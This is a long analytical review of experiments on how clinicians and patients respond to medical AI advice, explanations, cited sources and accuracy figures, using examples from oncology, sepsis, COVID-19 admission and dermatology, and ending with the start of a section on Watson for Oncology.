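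*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to show when it is useful to clinicians, because they focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance at the AI's own task. The radiotherapy study illustrates the problem. Its doctors trusted the AI, agreed with it and changed their doses, but there was no clear sign that patients would benefit. Performance at the AI's task can also mislead, because predicting recurrence more accurately does not ensure that a woman gets the treatment she would choose.

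None of these decisions affected a patient's care, and doctors may act differently when their decisions do. Niraula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which medical professionals behaved more conservatively in a prospective study than with past cases, and they expect the same with their own software. If so, experiments on past or invented patients may overstate how readily doctors follow a machine. Time pressure during real treatment could instead make doctors follow it more readily. Guberina and colleagues' physicians had about ten minutes to correct each outline, but no patient was on the treatment table.

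## Experiments with clinicians: explanations

In the myeloma experiment, a warning about the model's training data often did not change physicians' choices. An explanation might influence them more, because it concerns a particular patient and could reveal a mistake about her. Experiments can test whether physicians who see explanations make better decisions.

### What explanations show and hide

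A common form of explanation lists the facts about a patient that most influenced the algorithm's output. In an experiment reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), doctors choosing insulin doses saw a suggested dose and the features that contributed to it.

Developers often calculate these contributions as Shapley values, which divide up the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a model's average estimate of recurrence risk is 10%. Its estimate for one woman is 16% given only that she has affected lymph nodes, 12% given only that her tumour is high-grade, and 24% given both facts. The affected nodes add six points if they enter the calculation first and 12 if they enter second, so their Shapley value is the average, nine. The high grade adds two points if it enters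 first and eight if it enters second, so its value is five. Adding both values to the average estimate of 10% gives the woman's estimate of 24%.

A chart of these values can reveal that a model depends on something it shouldn't. The 2024 review *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied partly on whether a priest had visited. If visiting habits changed, its predictions could go wrong. But the chart of the woman's risk does not show that affected nodes add twice as much to the estimate when the tumour is high-grade. It also can't show whether the estimate is accurate, because the bars would still add up to 24% if her true risk were 12%.

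For images, software can highlight the regions that most affected a model's output. If a model rated a patient as high risk from a tissue slide, the software might highlight one corner of the slide. If that corner contained only a fold in the tissue, the pathologist would have good reason to disregard the result. If it contained tumour, the pathologist would know which region most affected the rating but not which features of it mattered. The rating could have depended on the shape of the cells, the immune cells among them or the darkness of the stain, which are all in the same place.

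Other systems show what happened to similar patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version of its screen compared five possible treatments and used colour to show how often clinicians had given each to similar patients. A doctor can see from this when few colleagues would do what the system recommends, but not whether those patients resembled hers in the ways that matter or whether the treatment explains how they fared. One participant put little weight on the comparison, saying "I'm highly suspect of what other people do."

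A language model can also give reasons in ordinary prose. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), one model estimated patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease and a language model wrote a report on each result. For a patient with a 10% risk, the report advised monitoring and changes in lifestyle. Unlike a bar chart, prose can connect a result to what the doctor might do next. But the stated reasons may have little to do with how the system reached its output. If a recommendation of chemotherapy depended mainly on a woman's age, for example, the explanation could still discuss only her lymph nodes. Afroogh and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of mismatch is common even when a language model explains its own answer step by step.

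### Liking an explanation and acting on it

Clinicians may like an explanation without following the advice more often, and following it more often may not improve their decisions. Many studies measure only whether clinicians like the explanation. For *DiagnoLLM*, three raters with clinical training scored 60 reports on criteria such as whether they agreed with the model's decision and whether the explanation fitted the result. High scores would show that the reports made sense to experts, but the raters did not have to treat patients or catch mistakes.

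Sivaraman and colleagues recorded treatment choices as well as opinions. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatment for four past patients each. The clinicians made the first decision without AI, the second with only a recommendation, the third with a chart of influential features added, and the fourth with the comparison of treatments. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what most clinicians had done for such patients.

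On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the system 0.8 points more useful and 1.1 points more helpful to their confidence with the feature chart than with the recommendation alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. Each percentage is based on only 24 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 20 percentage points. It also can't show whether more agreement would have been good, because nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients.

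The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, which showed why their choices differed from their opinions. Seven never let the system affect a decision. Twelve took parts of its advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but delaying a drug to raise blood pressure.

The feature chart also lacked the explanation the clinicians wanted. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and picks a treatment for each group. The chart showed why a patient belonged to her group, but not why that group should have that treatment. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would call for fluids rather than a blood-pressure drug. The chart had no information that could resolve this, and the clinician decided against the recommendation.

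Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found that explanations may not improve clinicians' opinion of a system, even when the clinicians want them. They tested CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients with only the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with an explanation. The explanation included a chart of influential features and a plot comparing the patient with all those whose records the developers had used to build the tool.

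Beforehand, 21 of the 23 clinicians said it was important that individual recommendations be explained. Afterwards, their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding had not clearly changed. About a third were more satisfied with the explained version, but nearly a quarter were less satisfied. While 22% felt more reassured, 35% felt less reassured. The plot may have contributed, because it showed that the tool had given some patients who died a score low enough for discharge. A clinician who feels less sure after seeing those errors may have understood the tool better.

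Clinicians who rate an algorithm's recommendations as more helpful can still be less likely to follow them. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those not at all familiar with it. But clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

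### Wrong advice with an explanation

An experiment can show whether explanations help doctors catch errors only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice. With that design, anything that makes people follow the system more often also makes them more accurate, so even a persuasive but uninformative explanation would count as a success.

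Jacobs and colleagues invented the recommendations to control which ones were wrong. Each clinician saw 17 cases in random order, five with no recommendation, eight with a right one and four with a wrong one. Five specialists had already rated every drug for every patient as the worst choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score for each case was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

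The clinicians saw some recommendations with no explanation and others with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Another listed four influential features of the patient's history. The last gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Mean score with right advice | Mean score with wrong advice |
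|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Influential features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them. Following every recommendation would have given them 0.667. They therefore gained little from good advice. Bad advice lowered their average score to 0.299, even though the researchers had changed only the top drug of the five on the screen and reasonable alternatives were still visible.

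The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues shows that wrong advice did harm and that no explanation clearly prevented it, but not that listing influential features added to the harm. They conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse, because wrong advice with influential features was the only combination that scored clearly below no advice. However, the relevant comparison is with wrong advice that had no explanation, and that gap is 0.036, well within the margins of error. The scores also depend on the judgement of five academics from one part of the United States, and some clinicians may have had good reasons to choose differently.

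Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They deliberately biased some of their models, making one, for example, predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

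| | Correct diagnoses without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without any AI. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points, though the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. In their case against explanations, Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point fall among clinicians who saw them, but don't mention that accuracy fell more among clinicians who saw none. Explanations clearly did not make the biased model safe, but the experiment doesn't show that they reduced accuracy further.

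Highlighting may be a poor way to expose this kind of bias. It can mark the parts of an X-ray that suggest old age, but it does not label them as signs of age. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many of them were probably not looking for such bias.

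*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment in which highlighted regions added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with highlighted regions as well. The last gain could easily be due to chance. It could also come from taking another look at the scan, since the highlighting always came last. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (about 16%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

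CORONET was wrong about two of the ten patients because it assesses only the likely severity of their COVID-19. One, Daniel, had received chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier, and the rapid breakdown of his tumour was making him ill. The tool recommended discharge, and 15 of the 23 professionals agreed. The other, Christine, also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. Her case came with an explanation, and 11 of the 23 wrongly discharged her. When the tool was right, the professionals made the correct decision nearly nine times in ten.

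Wysocki and colleagues list reduced automation bias among the benefits of explanations. The fall from 15 wrong discharges to 11 is consistent with that claim, but it compares two different patients, and Christine's danger may have been easier to spot. The feature chart could not have shown that danger, because it shows only what influenced the score and the tool does not take that emergency into account. The clinician has to notice that it is missing.

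### Sources attached to a language model's answer

A doctor cannot easily check the reasons a language model writes, but she can read a source it cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and passes the most relevant extracts to a language model. Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the extracts it cited. Before they could change their own answer, they had to say whether each extract supported CORA's.

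Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. As in the hundred invented cases, the effect depended on the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right, of which there were 219.

| Physician's view of the extracts | Physician wrong, CORA right: took CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
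| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The extracts could help physicians judge when to believe CORA. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting extract and 66% of the time when most did not. But physicians who thought an extract supported CORA's answer followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice.

Chanda and colleagues draw attention to the 15 right answers that physicians gave up in this way. But under-reliance led to more errors: the physicians rejected CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer 17 times. They ended up right in 141 of the 219 decisions and would have been right in 171 if they had always followed CORA. Even when a physician saw no support in the extracts, CORA rather than the physician was right in 50 of 75 cases. However, these were exam questions with one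 correct answer, and no patient was involved. In a clinic, the doctor often has information that the system lacks, and giving up a correct treatment on the system's advice may do more harm than sticking with a poor one.

The table does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not vary the quality of the extracts, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found the answer convincing may have read the extract more generously. The most worrying group had only 23 decisions, so the share of right answers that physicians kept could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The study also had no group that reconsidered each question without help.

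CORA gave physicians only its chosen answer and the extracts, so the experiment tested the effect of showing sources rather than written reasons. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. When it used GPT-5 instead, it answered 93.0% of a larger set of such questions correctly. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but the experiment cannot show whether they would notice the remaining errors.

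### Why doctors miss the errors

Doctors may judge a system competent because its output looks like an explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which lay people reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. Clinicians may be less easily swayed, since the placebo explanation in the antidepressant experiment had no clear effect on their choices. A source about the right disease and drug is more convincing than a placebo but can still fail to justify the answer. For example, a chatbot could tell a 45-year-old woman with a recurrence score of 22 to skip chemotherapy and cite the main result of TAILORx, although the trial's results for younger women are less reassuring.

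Checking also takes time. When the professionals in the CORONET study agreed with the tool, they typically spent 48 seconds on a patient without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. When they overruled it, they spent 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, though this increase could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the explanations made the professionals rely too much on the tool and so agree faster. But the cases with explanations always came second, so practice or boredom could also have sped them up. Thirty-eight seconds is little time to read a patient's history and blood results and also question a chart.

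Doctors cannot verify some explanations, however much time they have. If a chart attributes nine points of a patient's risk to her lymph nodes, the oncologist can confirm that the nodes are affected but has no independent way to check that nine is the right number. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanations tend to be less accurate in borderline cases, where a model's output is close to switching from one answer to the other. Doctors most need help with these cases.

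Explanations are more useful when the reader already knows something to compare them with. The priest's visit stands out because hospital staff know that priests do not cause deaths. One of the intensive-care clinicians noticed that the feature chart left out a pressure measurement they had expected the system to use. Explanations may also help clinicians who are unsure. In the CORONET study, 52% of the professionals found the tool more helpful in doubtful cases once it came with an explanation, and 22% found it less helpful. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study measured how helpful professionals found the tool, not whether their decisions improved.

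The insulin researchers designed a test of whether doctors use the content of an explanation. In ten cases, they shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. If doctors choose equally good doses with real and shuffled explanations, the content is not helping them. However, the researchers compared the two using a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a shuffled explanation could lower the score by making doctors less sure of doses that were just as good.

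### Deciding first and checking the evidence

A doctor who writes down her own decision before she sees the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement may prompt her to look again. In a 2021 online experiment with lay people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These measures reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by asking doctors which version they liked could therefore reject the safer one. The trial of the abdominal pain program also offers some support for having doctors decide first, since its forms made junior doctors commit to an initial diagnosis.

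Doctors who decide before seeing an algorithm's advice can still be misled by it. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, all the physicians answered before they saw CORA's answer, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. Physicians in the myeloma experiment also chose first, and many still switched. Neither experiment can show whether deciding first helps, because neither randomly assigned some doctors to decide first and others to see the advice from the start.

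The practice also has drawbacks. It adds a step to every decision, including the many in which doctor and system agree. It may also make doctors defend their first answer against good advice. The seven intensive-care clinicians who ignored the sepsis system were mostly confident in their own assessment before they considered its recommendation. If a system is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, as CORA was, making her resist its good and bad advice equally will lower her accuracy.

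Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify a system's recommendations instead of requiring the system to explain them. Citations seem to suit this, because a doctor can read a guideline without knowing how the model works. But CORA's physicians still accepted some extracts as support for wrong answers, even though the relevant sentences were highlighted and they had to judge every extract before they could change an answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could warn the doctor when its search found little, or indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject. They have not tested either idea, and the second requires software that can distinguish the two kinds of source. Checking sources is also slow, so the researchers left out questions with more than five extracts to limit how much participants had to read.

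## Experiments with patients and the public

A patient deciding about chemotherapy usually has no answer of her own to compare with an algorithm's, as the physicians who judged CORA's answers did. She has to judge the algorithm by other signs, such as what her oncologist thinks of it or how sensible its reasons sound. Researchers have tested how lay people respond to such signs, mostly with imagined consultations, quizzes and puzzles, and no participant's treatment depended on the result.

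### Accepting advice from a machine

In 2019 Chiara Longoni and colleagues proposed that people resist medical AI partly because of "uniqueness neglect", the concern that it will overlook what is particular about their own case. According to *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, people who feel physically unusual are less willing to let AI diagnose them. That paper looked for the same resistance to AI that rates moral character. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, a paper on the COVID-19 pandemic, cites an experiment in which people trusted medical AI less than a physician even when the two performed equally well. It also cites studies in which lay people welcomed an algorithm's advice on medical questions that seemed objective.

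The fear that an algorithm will overlook how a patient differs from others may be exaggerated, since people in the study of moral character overestimated how unusual they were. But the fear can also be justified. For example, a 38-year-old with breast cancer is right to ask whether a low Prosigna score means the same for her as for the patients in OPTIMA, because the trial excluded women under 40. Her oncologist can answer by checking who took part in the trial, without knowing how the test calculates its score.

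In 2021 Romain Cadario, Longoni and Carey Morewedge suggested that people also resist medical algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide. Someone who could not describe how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma may still feel that she could, and so regard only the algorithm as a black box. In one of their experiments, described by Science|Business, they ran two Google advertisements for an AI skin-cancer test, and the one that explained how the algorithm worked drew significantly more traffic. Cadario said that this kind of openness would "drive adoption". But adoption helps patients only if the test is good, and the same explanation might have drawn just as many people to a bad test.

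*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* (2022) found that people preferred a human doctor to AI-assisted care and liked fully autonomous AI least, even though they knew that AI could match experts' accuracy. Few cancer patients face that choice, since their oncologist is usually the one who consults the algorithm.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested whether patients mind how the doctor uses AI. In two online experiments in Germany in 2025, 489 people and then 570 imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including a detached-retina emergency and a routine glaucoma check. Each person read about only one approach: the doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features in the retinal images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

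In the first experiment, mean trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether doctors looked at the AI's output together with the images or after making their own assessment.

| How the doctor used AI (second experiment) | Trust in the decisions | Belief that the doctor overlooked one's own circumstances | Willingness to follow the advice |
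|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after own assessment | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after own assessment | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis again lowered trust, but only when the doctor saw it together with the images. Many participants wrote that they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and one wanted doctors to state their own view first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

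Having doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer reassured these participants, but it may not protect them. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers after seeing CORA's. A hospital could therefore gain patients' trust this way without improving its doctors' decisions. The vignettes can't show whether deciding first protects patients, because they didn't include what the AI had concluded or whether it was right.

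Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust. In the first experiment, it did not differ detectably between the groups. In the second, it was not clearly lower under even the least trusted arrangement than with no AI. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, so people may have agreed to be safe. They cite an experiment in which participants trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but would still have followed the AI's advice to have a biopsy.

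Patients with a low genomic score are advised to go without chemotherapy, which conflicts with their wish to be safe. Andrews and colleagues often found this conflict in the patients they interviewed about reduced chemotherapy. If it is as strong in the clinic, the eye vignettes overstate how readily a woman would skip chemotherapy because of an algorithm.

The participants were also about 25 on average, and most were employees studying part-time. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 189 of the 850 people in the second experiment because they couldn't say afterwards how the doctor had used AI or when. Including them barely changed the results. But the participants were reading at home with nothing at stake, and a patient who has just learned she has cancer may take in even less about how her doctor used an algorithm.

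### What accuracy figures change

In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), evidence that AI outperforms doctors significantly raised patients' willingness to choose it in a vignette, but substantial resistance remained.

In 2019 Ming Yin and colleagues studied how trust in a model depends on the accuracy people are told beforehand and the accuracy they see when they use it. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on how well the model then performed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated and experienced accuracy both influenced trust more than the confidence score for each prediction.

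Experiments in which people learn the right answer after every case are a poor guide to how a cancer patient would adjust her trust in an algorithm. She decides only once, so she cannot learn from experience how accurate the algorithm is and has only the stated figure or her oncologist's word for it.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, gave participants that kind of feedback. The participants, 272 American adults, read facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more, and the AI was right in 32 of those.

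| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did clearly better than people without AI. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens this comparison.

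Seeing the 80% figure made people follow the AI more often but no more selectively. Compared with participants who saw only the answer, those who also saw the figure had 32% higher odds of following the AI when it was right and 33% higher odds when it was wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance. In the hundred invented cases, this would raise both *f* and *g*.

Information about each case did help people judge when to follow the AI. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed it less often when it was wrong and unsure, but more often when it was wrong and confident. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's eight errors came with misleadingly high confidence. Showing confidence is therefore useful only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. These participants could also guess incomes nearly as well as the AI, which gave them some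 basis for overruling it. Patients could not estimate their own risk of recurrence nearly so well, so they would have less basis for overruling an AI.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether lay people act differently when a model's probabilities match observed rates. They recruited 150 online workers in the United States to say how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain, and 175 to act as loan officers. Each person judged 20 cases. Correcting the model's probabilities to match observed rates changed neither people's trust nor how closely their actions followed the predictions.

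However, the correction was small. It reduced the average error from about nine percentage points to less than one for probabilities of rain, and from about six points to less than one for loans. People answering on a five-point scale could easily miss such a change. Risk calibration may still matter to patients, because their estimated gain from chemotherapy depends on it.

Nizri and colleagues also tried altering the numbers to allow for how people perceive them. They used a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, in which a stated probability *p* feels like

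*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

The symbol ^ marks a power. When γ is 0.71, a value other researchers had estimated for Americans, a 90% chance feels like 79% and a 10% chance feels like 17%. If the formula describes the 68-year-old well, her 5% risk of dying of the cancer without chemotherapy feels like about 11%, and her 3% risk with it feels like about 8%. The two-point gain then feels like about three points.

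To offset this, Nizri and colleagues ran the formula backwards and displayed the probability that should feel like the true one. People's actions then followed the predictions more closely than with calibrated probabilities, though their stated trust did not change. The comparison measured how closely people followed the predictions, not how well they decided. The method would also be hard to defend in a clinic. To make a 5% risk feel like 5%, the screen would have to show the 68-year-old about 1.6%. A doctor who told her that would be giving her a false figure for her chance of dying, and she could not give informed consent based on it.

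Developers can also warn users about a model's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults, who judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Beforehand, some saw no examples, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result.

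People in the last group took in the warning, but it had little effect. Their trust in individual predictions and their estimates of accuracy differed slightly from those of people who had seen no examples, but not consistently across the analyses. Overall trust in the system did not differ after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. Trust calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants could not learn which lesions were cancerous.

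Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this difference comes from how the match is calculated. If everyone gave every prediction 70% trust, people whose cases the AI got 70% right would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases it got 50% right would appear 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed anything about the AI. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases and the introduction had similarly small effects, explaining 6.4% and 5.4% of the variation.

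### What explanations add

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's answer and its explanation separately to see what each contributed. Twenty-seven master's students in scientific and technical subjects solved up to 16 puzzles each, working out which picture completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a few lines of text or a heat map. The students could see on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

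The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though the explanation had not improved their accuracy. The sample is small, so a modest benefit from explanations could have gone undetected.

The 76% figure overstated how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the students, which helps explain why they stayed so far below it. The figure covered all puzzles, and it was a rough average of two systems, one of which had solved 87.9% of such puzzles and the other 62.5%, so it described neither. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. The students ended up right in 103 after seeing its answer and in 100 after the explanation. An oncologist's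 patient could make the same mistake by taking an algorithm's overall accuracy as the chance that it is right when it contradicts her doctor.

A second experiment, with 100 students, compared several kinds of support on the picture puzzles. Explanations, heat maps and probabilities were not clearly better than the AI's answer alone. In the third experiment, which had a different result, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question asked them to analyse a short written argument. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it got wrong.

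| What students saw with the AI's answer | AI right: student agreed | AI wrong: student found the right answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students would have scored 60% by always accepting the AI's answer, and only those who read its explanations did better. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, and the two kinds of task used different AI systems and explanations, so it is uncertain why explanations helped with one and not the other.

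A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find a faulty step by checking the AI's reasoning against the passage. With a picture puzzle, she has to translate the AI's words back into shapes. An explanation of a recurrence estimate is even harder to check, because the evidence is in the records of thousands of other women.

Explanations that point to something the reader can see may be more useful. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

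This result and the one from the picture puzzles can both be true, because Cohen and colleagues added an explanation after the answer and measured what changed, whereas Gor and colleagues observed explanations that already differed in quality. An AI that can point to the right clue may also be more likely to have the right answer, and players may have switched because the answer itself looked convincing. Gor and colleagues say their design cannot show cause. They also recorded the reasons teams gave when revising an answer. The reason was an explanation in only 4.4% of decisions and agreement between the AI systems in 54.8%.

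The quiz players also valued some features of explanations that had little to do with accuracy. The best signs of a correct answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, but players were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. A chatbot's answer about chemotherapy could easily have both features and still be wrong.

Chatbots also make it harder to separate advice from explanation, because they give the recommendation and the reasons in the same prose. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people notice when such prose is unreliable. They had a language model answer 150 health questions that doctors had already answered on a website. Between them, four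 physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. About 300 online participants across three experiments then read a selection of the model's and the doctors' answers.

Participants correctly identified whether a doctor or AI had written an answer about half the time, as they would have by guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. On average, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the low-accuracy AI answers, including potentially harmful advice.

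The comparison was partly of writing quality, since some of the doctors' replies were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. The "low accuracy" category was also broad. It included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth marked "yes", so some were doubtful rather than wrong. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones wouldn't be easier to spot, because a reader with no medical training has little to judge by except how clear and complete an answer seems.

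### With an oncologist in the room

Most of these participants had nobody to ask about the algorithm's advice. An oncologist can tell a patient that an estimate does not fit the patient's case, but she can also lead the patient to trust a poor algorithm by endorsing it. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed the answers to a doctor. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, people were more willing to choose AI when their own doctor nudged them towards it. But a promise that the doctor would explain the AI's advice and consider it in her decision had no such effect, which surprised the researchers.

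This result fits poorly with the written comments that Schaffernak and colleagues collected, where several people said they would trust the decision more if the doctor explained the AI. People may be wrong about what would persuade them. An explanation promised in a vignette is also much less than a real conversation, in which the patient can say that she doesn't understand or that she fears nerve damage more than a small rise in risk.

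None of the experiments tested how fear affects a woman's judgement. It could make her agree to whatever the oncologist suggests, or insist on chemotherapy however low her genomic score. Researchers could study this in women awaiting a genomic result by randomly assigning how oncologists present it, for example with or without an account of how the test performed in similar women. They could then ask each woman how much she expects chemotherapy to help her and compare her answer with the trial evidence. They could also check whether her choice matches what she had said beforehand about side effects and recurrence. Neither check requires knowing whether her cancer would have returned.

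The quiz teams' reliance on agreement applies more directly to the consultation. When one of the two AI systems backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. A patient will probably be reassured when her oncologist and an algorithm agree, and she has good reason to be if each reached the conclusion separately. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if the oncologist read the algorithm's output before forming an opinion, and the patient won't know whether that happened unless she asks.

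## Systems in use

Researchers rarely know the right answer once a hospital has bought a system or a patient has acted on its advice, so their findings depend heavily on what they compare the advice with. They mostly compared the advice of IBM's Watson for Oncology with local doctors' decisions.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a system for recommending cancer treatments. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of it, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. By then more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the system.

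A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The screen listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had decided what belonged in each group. They told IBM's engineers which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment they preferred for each kind of patient. The engineers trained the system to reproduce these preferences, without using data on which patients had lived longest.

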